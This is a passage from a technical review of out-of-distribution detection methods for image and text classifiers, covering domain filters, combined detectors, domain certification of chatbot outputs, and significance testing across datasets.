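For ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues report that out-of-domain FPR@95 falls from 25.6 to 13.9 per cent for Mahalanobis distance and from 52.7 to 41.7 per cent for energy. They also report in-domain gains, which the filter can't provide. However, the headline figures don't match the results for the eight individual datasets, which average 22.5 and 15.6 per cent for Mahalanobis distance, a gain of 6.9 points instead of 11.6. On unseen classes, the individual results give a gain of 5.2 points instead of 11.1.

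The paper doesn't compare this training with the domain filter. But the filter's tests include all eight of the paper's datasets, and the untreated ResNet-50 has similar errors in both sets of tests, so averaging the individual results, including those for rocks, allows a rough comparison.

| In-domain / out-of-domain FPR@95 | No remedy | Domain filter | Teacher-guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
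| Nearest neighbours | 71.5 / 35.3 | 71.2 / 9.0 | 68.4 / 22.7 |
| ReAct | 73.4 / 55.6 | 74.0 / 11.9 | 71.5 / 37.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 68.9 / 22.9 | 69.1 / 17.4 | 63.2 / 15.6 |

The filter did much better than the training on other domains with nearest neighbours and ReAct. With Mahalanobis distance, the training was slightly ahead, but the filter's published figures for that detector look too pessimistic. The training improved in-domain detection with all three detectors. It also did better on rocks, reducing the error of nearest neighbours from 60.4 to 40.4 per cent, compared with 52.5 for the filter at its default percentile. The training has no distance threshold that a few odd photographs could inflate. Neither paper tests a teacher-guided classifier behind a domain filter, which might combine the training's in-domain gains with the filter's out-of-domain gains.

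The training may not work for the reason Yang and colleagues give. They say that the error falls in proportion to the increase in effective rank, which measures how many directions the vectors use. Their chart of this relationship omits three of the eight datasets, including yoga. On yoga images, the effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but the error of nearest neighbours fell by less than six points and that of Mahalanobis distance rose slightly. Making the vectors more varied evidently isn't enough if the added variation doesn't help to separate other domains.

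#### What it costs

A filter can be added in front of a classifier that is already running, without retraining it. Teacher-guided training requires the developer to retrain the classifier and also pass each training image through the teacher. The finished system is as fast as the original, whereas a filter runs DINOv2 and a nearest-neighbour search on every input.

Retraining can also change the classifier's accuracy. It rose by 7.7 percentage points on rocks and 4.8 on food, changed by about 0.1 points or less on four datasets, and fell by 4.1 on yoga. A filter never changes the classifier's predictions, although it withholds about 1 per cent of them on ordinary inputs.

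Detectors that use the logits don't always benefit from a domain filter. On clothing images, the energy score's out-of-domain error rose from 15.8 to 53.7 per cent, even though its average over all eight datasets improved. The best value of $\lambda$ also depends on the detector. When Yang and colleagues varied it on satellite photographs, ReAct's out-of-domain FPR@95 fell from 36.1 per cent at $\lambda = 0.5$ to 14.6 at $\lambda = 2$. For SCALE, which rescales the network's activations, it was lowest at $\lambda = 1$, at 10.2 per cent, and rose to 24.5 at $\lambda = 2$. A developer without OOD images has no direct way to choose between these settings.

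Distance-based detectors gained much less when the student was also a DINOv2. Out-of-domain FPR@95 fell from 31.9 to 30.0 per cent for nearest neighbours and from 22.3 to 21.5 for Mahalanobis distance. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher adds little when the student starts from the same pretrained weights. The same limit could apply to text, where the obvious teacher for a fine-tuned RoBERTa is RoBERTa before fine-tuning. A domain filter uses the pretrained vectors directly, so it doesn't need the two models to start from different pretrained weights. In the image tests, it worked about as well with a fine-tuned DINOv2 as with ResNet-50.

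## How have domain checks and detectors been combined for text?

Yang and colleagues tested their domain filter on eleven image datasets. There seems to be no published test on text of the same design, in which a filter on pretrained features runs before a second OOD detector. Most research on text merges two scores into one, and the few systems with separate stages divide the task between those stages differently.

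### Two-stage systems for customer requests

The nearest text system to the image filter is a gate by Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*. MiniLM is a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, which stays frozen. Xu and colleagues split the training requests for each intent into two clusters, and give each cluster a radius

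$$r = \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's requests to its centre. A new request passes the gate if it lies within the radius of at least one cluster. Fine-tuned classifiers then choose one of the known intents for it.

On CLINC150, Banking77 and a set of StackOverflow questions, the gate improved the F1 score for out-of-scope requests by 0.85 to 17.12 per cent over earlier methods. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of out-of-scope requests caught. It can't be converted to FPR@95, and it depends on the share of test requests that are out of scope. If all intents have equally many test requests, a gate that rejects everything has an F1 of 86 per cent when a quarter of the intents are known and 40 per cent when three quarters are known. Xu and colleagues found that every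 method's F1 fell as the share of known intents rose. They attribute this to greater overlap in meaning, but part of the fall is probably due to the smaller share of out-of-scope requests.

No second detector follows the gate, so the frozen encoder has to detect unseen intents as well as other domains, which requires tight boundaries. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for CLINC150 and 1 for the other datasets. If the distances were normally distributed, 31 per cent of a cluster's training requests would lie outside its radius at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 16 per cent at $\lambda = 1$, though some of those would fall inside another cluster. The image filter rejects only about 1 per cent of ID inputs because a later detector handles unseen classes.

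In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) first label each request with a small fine-tuned classifier, DistilBERT. They use the classifier's embedding of the request to score how uncertain the label is. Only uncertain requests go to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, which chooses among the classifier's top three intents or answers that none fits. To train Llama to reject all three without OOD data, they paired in-scope requests with three wrong intents.

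On three public datasets from live chatbots, the average F1 was 0.761 when the system used its most generous routing threshold and 0.757 when it sent everything to Llama. The first stage, DistilBERT, therefore saved computation without lowering F1. But this system rejects a request only if both stages flag it, whereas a system with a domain filter rejects it if either stage does. Fine-tuning can make text from another domain look in-distribution to DistilBERT, which would then answer it without sending it to Llama.

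### GNOME merges two distances

Chen and colleagues proposed GNOME after finding that fine-tuning helps to detect unseen classes but hides changes of background. It calculates a text's Mahalanobis distance twice, once with pretrained features ($M_{\text{pre}}$) and once with fine-tuned features ($M_{\text{ft}}$), and averages the two after putting them on a common scale:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{M_{\text{pre}}(x) - \mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{M_{\text{ft}}(x) - \mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right]$$

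The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from ID validation texts. Suppose pretrained distances average 800 with a standard deviation of 100, and fine-tuned distances average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A text with a pretrained distance of 800 and a fine-tuned distance of 90 is at the pretrained mean but four standard deviations above the fine-tuned mean. Its GNOME score, the average of 0 and 4, is 2, which is high. If the raw distances were averaged instead, the extra 40 points would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the pretrained distances.

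| FPR@95, per cent | Background shift | Semantic shift | Mean of the eight pairs | SST-2 → other tasks | 20 Newsgroups → other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained distance | **29.9** | 70.7 | 50.3 | 35.8 | **0.0** |
| Fine-tuned distance | 81.0 | **33.9** | 57.4 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuned distance, margin loss | 51.7 | 37.6 | 44.6 | 29.4 | 18.5 |
| GNOME | 36.9 | 36.1 | **36.5** | **26.0** | **0.0** |

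(Bold marks the lowest value in each column.)

GNOME's mean FPR@95 over the eight pairs is 8.13 points lower than the previous best, set by the margin loss. Over the two cross-task columns, its mean is 4.88 points lower than the pretrained distance's. It isn't the best method on any of the eight pairs, but it does better than the worse of its two components on all of them. Someone who knew the kind of shift in advance and chose the right features each time would average 31.9 per cent.

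GNOME beats both distances in the first cross-task column, which is the best evidence that they complement each other. The gain doesn't come simply from using two models. Averaging the distances from two fine-tuned models trained with different random seeds gave a mean of 56.1 per cent over the eight pairs, and averaging over five such models gave 55.4 per cent.

GNOME's 8.13-point lead depends on how the baselines pool the text. With the average of first- and last-layer token vectors, the pretrained distance alone had a mean of 41.8 per cent, which was better than the margin loss. GNOME had a mean of 35.9 per cent with the same pooling, so its lead shrinks to about 6 points. GNOME still had the lowest mean error with other models, but it rose to 51.0 per cent with BERT-base and 44.9 per cent with RoBERTa-large.

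Without the common scale, GNOME's error fell by about 3 points under semantic shift but rose by about 7 points under background shift and across tasks. Chen and colleagues also tried joining or averaging the vectors themselves before measuring distance, which raised the error under semantic shift by more than 20 points.

Joined vectors may work better if a classifier learns how to use them. In *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025), a small network takes vectors from a general sentence encoder and from one adapted to unlabelled text in the target domain. The network learns the known intents plus an extra out-of-scope class, with questions from another dataset and artificial mixtures of known intents as outliers. Rashwan and colleagues report F1 gains of 8 to 20 per cent on out-of-scope requests. GNOME uses no outliers, so the two results don't show which way of merging is better.

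DROID also rejects a request if its highest class probability is below a threshold. This threshold can be set in two ways. The first is to choose the value that gives the highest accuracy on known intents in the validation data. If those data contain only ID requests, raising the threshold can only turn correct answers into rejections, so this method leads to a very low threshold. The second is to fix the share of ID requests to accept, which avoids this problem.

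### Where merging and gating disagree

Suppose a bank's assistant has pretrained and fine-tuned scores on GNOME's common scale, and the two scores are independent and normally distributed on ID requests. Their average then has a standard deviation of 0.71, so a merged detector needs a threshold of 1.16 to accept 95 per cent of ID requests. A domain filter that rejects 1 per cent of ID requests needs a threshold of 2.33 on the pretrained score. The detector after it needs a threshold of 1.75 on the fine-tuned score to bring the total rejected to 5 per cent.

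| Request | Pretrained score | Fine-tuned score | Average | Merged detector | Filter, then detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe that mentions "transfer" and "balance" | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | accepts | **rejects** |
| An unsupported banking request in ordinary wording | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | accepts | **rejects** |
| A question about car insurance | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | **rejects** | accepts |

When the two scores are averaged, a normal score can offset an abnormal one, which is why the recipe and the unsupported request are not flagged. Gating misses the insurance question because it doesn't count moderate evidence, even when both scores suggest the input is out-of-distribution.

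Averaging hurts GNOME somewhat, as Yang and colleagues expect. It is 7 points worse than the pretrained distance under background shift and 2 points worse than the fine-tuned distance under semantic shift. But Chen and colleagues also tried taking the larger of the two scaled distances, which behaves much like a gate. This was slightly worse than averaging in all three settings, with 38.3 per cent under background shift, 37.9 under semantic shift and 14.0 across tasks. It is the closest thing to a comparison of merging and gating on text, and gating showed no advantage. A filter limited to 1 per cent of ID texts might still behave differently.

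### Combining the layers of one model

A developer can also look for the missing information inside the fine-tuned model, since its earlier layers may keep more of what pretraining taught them. Darrin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, found that the last layer was rarely the best for detection and that the best layer changed with the OOD dataset. They combine all the layers in four steps:

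1. Calculate an OOD score for the text at every layer and for every class. With 12 layers and 150 classes this gives 1,800 scores.
2. For each class, reduce the 12 layer scores to one number.
3. Take the lowest of the 150 numbers, because an ID text should look ordinary for at least one class.
4. Compare the result with a threshold.

Averaging the layer scores in step 2 would discard the pattern across layers. If ID texts usually score about 2 at one layer and 8 at another, a text that scores 8 and 2 has the same average but is unusual. Darrin and colleagues therefore train a second anomaly detector on the patterns of ID training texts. One option is an isolation forest, which measures how many random splits it takes to separate a pattern from the rest. Another is integrated rank-weighted depth, which measures how central a pattern is among the others.

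The tests covered six language models on more than 180 pairs of datasets in English, French, German and Spanish. OOD is the positive class in the figures.

| Mean FPR@95, per cent | Last layer only | Average over layers | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 25 | 59 | **19** |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest training text | 22 | 25 | **12** |
| Rank-weighted depth | 79 | 47 | **34** |

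The isolation forest improved all three scores, but averaging more than doubled the error of Mahalanobis distance. The best combination scored each layer by cosine similarity and combined the layers' scores using rank-weighted depth, with a mean FPR@95 of 2 per cent and an AUROC of 99. Using rank-weighted depth to combine Mahalanobis distances, however, raised their error from 25 to 44 per cent.

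That 2 per cent is a mean across tests, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This is about the largest spread possible for rates between 0 and 100 with a mean this low, so nearly all the tests must have had an error close to 0 and roughly one in 50 an error close to 100. The OOD texts in each pair come from a different dataset, so the benchmark mostly tests changes of domain and task, not unseen classes.

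A developer who reproduces the method has to exclude each training text from its own nearest-neighbour search. Otherwise, each text's nearest neighbour is itself, with a similarity of 1 at every layer, which makes the reference patterns useless.

### A scope gate built from sparse features

Shaheen and Mendelson also follow a text through the layers, but they use a frozen Gemma 2 model and need neither class labels nor fine-tuning. Their gate decides whether a request falls within an agent's scope:

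1. Run the request through Gemma 2 and collect each token's vector after every layer.
2. Pass the vectors through a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained for that layer, and average each feature over the tokens.
3. Drop features that are active in a large share of general text, since they reveal little about the domain.
4. Keep the ten strongest remaining features at each layer and discard their strengths. The request is now a sequence of sets, with ten features in each.
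5. Score how unusual the steps from each set to the next are, using a Markov model learned from ID texts.

The Markov model considers only neighbouring layers. If $C(i,j)$ is the number of ID texts in which feature $i$ is active at one layer and feature $j$ at the next, the model estimates

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{C(i,j) + \alpha}{\sum_{m} C(i,m) + \alpha D}$$

where $D$ is the number of features and the small constant $\alpha$ keeps unseen steps from having zero probability. The OOD score is the average of $-\log p(j \mid i)$ over all 100 pairs of active features at each step, and then over all steps.

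For example, suppose feature $i$ stands for account balances and is active in 200 ID texts. Each text has ten active features at the next layer, so the sum in the denominator is 2,000. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $D = 16{,}000$, a next-layer feature that was active in 150 of those texts has a probability of 0.069 and adds 2.7 to the total before averaging, while one that was active in none of them adds 12.3.

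Shaheen and Mendelson compared the gate with the likelihood ratio.

| FPR@95, per cent | Gate, 2B | Gate, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 11.0 | 6.7 | **0.3** | 0.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups → MNLI | 19.8 | 16.3 | **0.3** | **0.3** |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 3.3 | 4.7 | **0.2** | 0.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups → IMDB | 62.4 | 33.6 | **0.7** | 1.7 |
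| AG News, one topic → the other three | **36** | 47 | 73 | 75 |
| ROSTD, unsupported requests | 17.6 | 20.7 | **16.9** | 26.0 |
| SNIPS, two held-out intents | 15.3 | 31.5 | 15.3 | **8.7** |
| CLINC150, out-of-scope requests | 83.3 | **48.3** | 56.1 | 64.4 |

(2B and 9B are the sizes of the Gemma 2 models, in billions of parameters. The AG News row averages four tests, and bold marks the lowest value in each row.)

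Compared with the likelihood ratio, the gate did worst on the tests that are usually easiest. With 20 Newsgroups as ID and MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing inference, as OOD, the gate's error was 16 to 20 per cent, while the likelihood ratio's was 0.3 per cent. On AG News, the gate halved the likelihood ratio's error, at least with the smaller model. These results make the gate an odd choice for a first stage, which mainly has to catch texts from other domains. It might be more useful after a filter, where it would score texts that differ only in topic.

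Some of its errors on AG News look more like doubtful labels. With business news as ID, the technology stories with the lowest OOD scores were mainly about earnings and markets, such as a report of higher profits at Intel. Shaheen and Mendelson explain these low scores by listing the feature steps with the highest $-\log p$. But those steps raised the scores the most, so they are weak evidence for why the scores were low.

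On CLINC150, the 2B model wrongly flagged 83 per cent of ID requests to catch 95 per cent of the out-of-scope ones. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to a "representation resolution mismatch". The dataset's 150 intents are very specific, while the sparse features stand for broader concepts, so many intents share the same features and the steps between layers form no stable pattern. The 9B model's lower error on CLINC150 is consistent with this, but it did worse than the 2B model on AG News, ROSTD and SNIPS. The dataset's breadth could also be responsible, because requests about banking, cooking and travel together produce so many different steps that few steps in a new request would look unusual. A larger autoencoder, which they suggest for future work, would help distinguish the two explanations, because finer features should fix the mismatch but would not change the dataset's breadth.

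The sparse features matter more than the choice of model for the steps. On AG News, replacing the Markov model with a recurrent neural network raised the mean FPR@95 only from 37.1 to 39.2 per cent. With another sequence model, replacing the sparse features with Gemma's raw activations raised the mean from 38.4 to 63.8 per cent.

### Putting a limit on off-topic answers

A user who wants off-topic help from a chatbot may design a prompt to get past an input filter. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) therefore check the output instead. They prove an upper limit on the probability that a system returns a given off-topic response $y$, whatever prompt $x$ the user sends.

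Their algorithm, VALID, needs a general language model $L$ and a small guide model $G$ trained only on text from the permitted domain. The general model writes a response of $N$ tokens, and the system returns it only if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \leq kN$$

where $k$ sets how strict the check is. Otherwise the general model tries again, and after $T$ failed attempts the system declines to answer. The resulting system $M$ satisfies

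$$M(y \mid x) \leq 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

The system can return $y$ only if $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, so each attempt produces and accepts $y$ with probability at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. Since there are at most $T$ attempts, the probability of returning $y$ is at most $T \cdot 2^{kN} G(y)$. The guide model does not take the prompt as input, so no prompt can raise this limit.

With $k = 5$ and $T = 1$, if the guide gives the tokens of an off-topic response an average probability of 1/256, or $2^{-8}$, the limit for a 50-token response is $2^{-150}$, about $10^{-45}$. For a 10-token response the limit is looser, about $10^{-9}$. If the guide gives the tokens of an on-topic response an average probability of 1/8, the limit exceeds 1 and so has no effect.

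Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. With $k$ set to reject 10 per cent of on-topic responses, 95 per cent of off-topic ones had a limit below $10^{-10}$. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any particular long text is improbable. Even a model that wrote only off-topic text, choosing between two equally likely options for each token, would give each 50-token response a probability of about $10^{-15}$. They therefore also compared the limit with the general model's own probability for the same response. In the medical test, the limit was typically 24 orders of magnitude lower than that probability.

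The guarantee covers only one response at a time. Limiting the chance of any off-topic response would require adding up the limits for every possible one, which cannot be done in practice. Emde and colleagues instead take the highest limit over a finite test set of off-topic responses. To keep this highest limit below $10^{-5}$ in the medical test, the system had to reject 15 per cent of on-topic responses. Its score on PubMedQA, a medical question benchmark, fell from 73.4 to 66.7 per cent, and a limit of $10^{-10}$ reduced it to 47.7 per cent.

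Because the guide doesn't use the prompt, it can also accept an answer that is on-topic only when read without the question. For example, a tax assistant might answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower, and the guide could accept this because it is also a sensible answer to a question about tax returns.

### How one might build a two-stage filter for text

The following design adapts the image filter to a text classifier. It is a construction from the methods above, not a tested result.

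1. Set aside some ID texts for calibration and others for testing, and train the classifier on the rest.
2. Fit a single Gaussian to the pretrained vectors of the training texts, ignoring their labels. The filter's score is the Mahalanobis distance from it.
3. Set the filter's threshold so that it rejects 1 per cent of the calibration texts.
4. Calculate a second Mahalanobis distance with the fine-tuned features, using the class means. Set its threshold on the calibration texts that passed the filter, so that the two stages together reject 5 per cent.
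5. Test the system on other domains and on unseen classes separately, and record how many OOD texts each stage catches.

With 2,000 calibration texts, the filter would reject 20 and the detector another 80. The filter's true rejection rate would probably be between 0.6 and 1.4 per cent. With 200, the filter's threshold would depend on the two most unusual texts, so a developer with little data might do better with GNOME's average.

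A Mahalanobis filter shouldn't set its threshold with training texts, as the image filter did with training images, because a Gaussian with 768 coordinates fits its training data too closely. If the vectors were Gaussian and there were 5,000 training texts, the squared distances would average 768 for training texts and about 908 for new ID texts. The standard deviation would be only about 40, so a threshold that rejected 1 per cent of training texts would reject most new ones.

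Such a filter would probably help less when both domains consist of informal online writing. On the toxicity pairs described earlier, the pretrained distance missed many OOD texts even when its threshold rejected 5 per cent of ID texts, and a filter limited to rejecting 1 per cent would miss at least as many. A fair test would compare the filter with each distance alone and with both versions of GNOME, all at the same false-alarm rate.

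## How can one tell whether a gain holds across datasets?

Researchers usually test a detector on several datasets and report the mean FPR@95. A lower mean can come from small gains on every dataset or from one large gain that outweighs several losses. A developer with a new dataset needs to know which of these happened, but the mean alone doesn't show it.

### What a mean leaves out

Yang and colleagues published their image filter's results for each dataset as well as the mean. With nearest neighbours on ResNet-50, the filtered detector's mean out-of-domain FPR@95 is 7.1 per cent over all eleven datasets and 2.5 per cent without the rock photographs. The rate is below 2.5 per cent on eight of the eleven, so both means are higher than the rate on a typical dataset. It is 11.4 per cent on yoga and 52.5 per cent on rocks, which alone contribute 4.8 of the 7.1 points. The median over all eleven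 is 1.5 per cent with the filter and 31.3 per cent without it.

Yang and colleagues disclose that they left out the rocks dataset, but a developer whose own data behave like that dataset can't leave them out. A rule that needs only ID data would be a better way to exclude datasets. For example, "don't use the filter if its distance threshold exceeds 1.4" would exclude rocks but keep food. The rule would then be part of the method, and the mean over the remaining datasets would be a fair estimate for anyone who followed it. But the 1.4 cut-off comes from these same datasets, so it would need testing on new ones.

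The next table shows nearest neighbours on the fine-tuned DINOv2, with OOD as the positive class.

| FPR@95, per cent | In-domain, no filter | In-domain, filter | Out-of-domain, no filter | Out-of-domain, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 77.6 | 87.5 | 48.7 | 0.8 |
| Playing cards | 69.7 | 82.6 | 21.7 | 8.8 |
| Colon tissue | 31.2 | 33.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Satellite photographs | 29.8 | 33.1 | 23.4 | 0.8 |
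| Clothing | 68.5 | 68.9 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Food | 70.8 | 72.4 | 48.4 | 2.1 |
| Waste | 79.2 | 79.7 | 45.8 | 1.4 |
| Yoga poses | 79.2 | 81.1 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Rocks | 90.0 | 91.5 | 72.1 | 57.9 |
| *Mean without rocks* | 61.9 | 65.2 | 25.4 | 3.2 |

(The mean also covers plant leaves and kidney tissue.)

With the filter, mean in-domain error rises by 3.3 points, but it rises by 9.9 on butterflies and 12.9 on playing cards, and those two datasets account for about 70 per cent of the increase. Error still rises on at least nine of the eleven datasets, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. Yang and colleagues describe the filter's effect on in-domain detection as very small, but ran significance tests only on the out-of-domain results.

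The number of neighbours $k$ in the second stage is a more likely cause of the large rises than the filter. The butterfly collection has about 37 images per species, so the 50th neighbour of any butterfly belongs to a different species, and the choice of $k$ could matter a great deal. If the detector keeps its old threshold, the filter should add only about one point, because the system still catches at least 95 per cent of the unseen classes and the only extra ID images it flags are those the filter rejects. With ReAct or Mahalanobis distance behind the same filter, the error on butterflies and cards changed by less than a point. A reader who saw only the 3.3-point mean would have no reason to check $k$.

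### Ranking the differences

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test measures how consistent a set of paired differences is. It has four steps:

1. For each dataset, subtract the new detector's error from the old one's.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets on which the new detector did worse.
4. Work out how often random signs would give a sum at least that small. This is the one-sided p-value.

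AP-OOD's translation results are a good example because its mean FPR@95 is lower than those of perplexity and entropy by similar amounts. The table uses the output scores that Hofmann and colleagues report for the version of AP-OOD trained without outliers. A positive gain means that AP-OOD had the lower FPR@95.

| Test set | Gain over entropy | Signed rank | Gain over perplexity | Signed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
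| Information technology | 42.3 | 8 | 18.5 | 8 |
| Medical texts | 28.0 | 7 | 8.2 | 6 |
| Film subtitles | 26.5 | 6 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Koran | −25.4 | −5 | 11.3 | 7 |
| News, 2014 | −8.8 | −4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Law | 5.5 | 3 | 2.6 | 3 |
| News discussions, test | −3.9 | −2 | 4.1 | 4 |
| News discussions, development | −3.8 | −1 | 4.6 | 5 |
| *Mean gain* | 7.5 | | 6.7 | |

Against entropy, the negative ranks add up to 12. Eight differences can have $2^8 = 256$ patterns of signs, and 59 of these give a sum of 12 or less, so the p-value is 59/256, or 0.23. Against perplexity, there are no negative ranks. Only one of the 256 patterns has none, so the p-value is 1/256, or 0.004. The mean gain over entropy is larger, but it is much weaker evidence of a consistent improvement.

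Because the test uses ranks, one extreme result has limited influence. If the gain over entropy on information technology were 60 points instead of 42, the mean gain would rise by more than two points and the p-value would stay the same. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful for two sets of news discussions from the same source. If they are merged, AP-OOD still beats perplexity on all seven remaining pairs, with a p-value of 1/128.

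*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) applies the test on a larger scale, citing a 2006 paper by Demšar for its use across datasets. It compares six image monitors over 27 OOD datasets and two networks, giving 54 pairs for each comparison. The monitors ranked differently at detecting OOD images than at detecting the network's own errors, so a gain in OOD detection can hold across dozens of datasets without improving error detection, which is the task that matters.

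### Five seeds and 33 tests

Yang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test in another way. They trained each classifier with five random seeds on each dataset and tested whether the filter lowered the out-of-domain error of nearest neighbours across those five runs. It did so in every run, for all eleven datasets and all three kinds of classifier. That makes 33 tests, each with the same p-value:

$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} = 0.03125$$

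This is the lowest one-sided p-value that five pairs can give. A two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, in which all five runs get worse, so its lowest p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 level however large the gains are. A one-sided test is defensible here because the design of the filter predicts the direction, but the researchers should choose it before they see the results.

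Running 33 tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If the filter had no effect and the tests were independent, on average about one of the 33 would still reach 0.03125 by chance, and the probability of at least one would be 65 per cent. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/33 \approx 0.0015$. Five seeds can't produce a value that low, but ten can, because their lowest possible one-sided value is 1/1024.

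The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict method that limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. It compares the largest of the 33 p-values with the full 0.05, so all 33 results would pass if the tests were one-sided and none would if they were two-sided. The conclusion for each dataset therefore depends on the choice of test and correction. There is much less doubt that the filter helps in general, because chance would be very unlikely to produce 33 results in the same direction.

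Yang and colleagues also conclude that the filter "never harms" out-of-domain performance. Five successes in five runs can't establish that for any one dataset. A filter that harmed performance in 45 per cent of runs would still succeed five times in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

### More seeds or more datasets?

A developer with a new dataset would learn more from a test across datasets. Take one classifier, average its five seeds within each dataset, and count each dataset once. The filter improved the mean out-of-domain error on eleven datasets out of eleven, so

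$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{11} = \tfrac{1}{2048} \approx 0.0005$$

Even the two-sided p-value is below 0.001. Leaving out rocks would double it, because the filter improved the result on rocks, though only slightly. Including rocks therefore makes the mean worse but the test result stronger, and a paper should report both.

A test across seeds checks whether the gain would hold if someone repeated the experiment on the same dataset. A test across datasets checks whether it would hold on another dataset of the same kind, provided that the eleven datasets are a fair sample of that kind. Whether they are is a matter of judgement, because Yang and colleagues assembled them from public collections. Treating all 55 combinations of seed and dataset as independent pairs would make the p-value far too small, because five runs on yoga photographs still cover only one domain.

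Both tests reuse the same eight OOD sources and the same frozen DINOv2, so neither covers a new kind of OOD input or a text encoder. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for AP-OOD. They say it is unclear how well results on particular datasets indicate a general ability to detect OOD inputs, because most plausible inputs remain untested.

Changing the seed in the filter experiments also changes which classes are held out, and therefore the ID data. The yoga collection has six classes, so there are only 15 ways to hold out two, and any two of the resulting training sets share at least two of their four classes. The five runs are therefore not pure repeats on the same data, but they overlap too much to count as separate datasets.

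*Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) measures how much such splits affect results on images. It reports 1,000 runs per dataset, each with randomly chosen known classes. It then simulates the usual experiment 10,000 times, each time drawing five runs per method and counting the method with the best average as the winner. On Tiny ImageNet, scored by AUPR with OOD as the positive class, every method, including the plain softmax baseline, won more than 15 per cent of the time, so a paper using five splits could report almost any of them as the best by chance. Running both detectors on the same splits, as Yang and colleagues did, removes part of this noise, because a hard split is hard for both.

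### Choices made before the test

A significance test can't correct for an advantage that one detector gained earlier, such as from tuning on OOD data. Yang and colleagues selected settings using the validation images of Tiny ImageNet, whose test images are one of their eight out-of-domain sources. The two sets share no images, but they come from the same source, so a detector could learn to recognise that source instead of unfamiliar images in general.

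In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted each detector twice for image classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. They first fitted it on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half, which is the usual check. They then fitted it on the other OOD datasets instead and tested it on the same half. The difference in AUROC is the part of the gain that came from having seen that dataset.

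| AUROC, per cent | ImageNet, same source | ImageNet, new source | CIFAR-100, same source | CIFAR-100, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing fitted | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Neural network on the same 13 scores | 93.4 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 79.8 |
| Linear fit on the whole feature vector | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

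On ImageNet, the most flexible linear fit appears to gain 9.8 points over the unfitted score, but the gain falls to 2.5 points when the source changes. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1.

If images from one collection of textures mostly land near the "honeycomb" class, a fit can learn to flag whatever lies near honeycomb. That works on the other half of the collection but hardly at all on photographs of anything else. Overfitting to individual images can't explain the false gain, because the test images were always new. To check whether the nearby classes could, Lee and Kang gave the same linear method each image's distances to all the classes, either in a fixed class order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the distances but hides which class is nearby, and it reduced the false gain on every network. The number of fitted parameters had much less effect.

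Lee and Kang also tested the common practice of choosing one constant on a validation dataset, and found no false gain. This is reassuring for the domain filter, which has only a few settings. In the colon results, the filter's average gain over plain nearest neighbours is 13.0 points with Tiny ImageNet, the source used for tuning, and 14.2 without it, so the gain doesn't depend on that source. Results also improved on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, which, unlike the other photograph collections, don't resemble Tiny ImageNet.

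The size of AP-OOD's gain also depends heavily on its settings. Hofmann and colleagues used outlier texts to choose them, here from 20 combinations of $\beta$, which controls how sharply the detector weights tokens, and the number of vectors per head. The outliers came from C4, which isn't among the test sets, so the choice looks legitimate. In a separate experiment on summarisation inputs, the mean FPR@95 was 4.0 per cent at $\beta = 0.25$, 10.9 at $\beta = 1$, 18.2 at $\beta = 2$ and 25.4 at the smallest non-zero $\beta$.

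On CNN and Daily Mail articles, AP-OOD's error rose from 11.1 to 63.3 per cent as $\beta$ increased from 0.25 to 2, although Hofmann and colleagues call the results relatively insensitive to $\beta$ over that range. Every non-zero setting had a lower mean error than the best earlier detector, which averaged 27.8 per cent. AP-OOD's lead on summarisation therefore looks reliable, but a developer without suitable outliers might see an improvement of anywhere from 2 to 24 points, depending on $\beta$.

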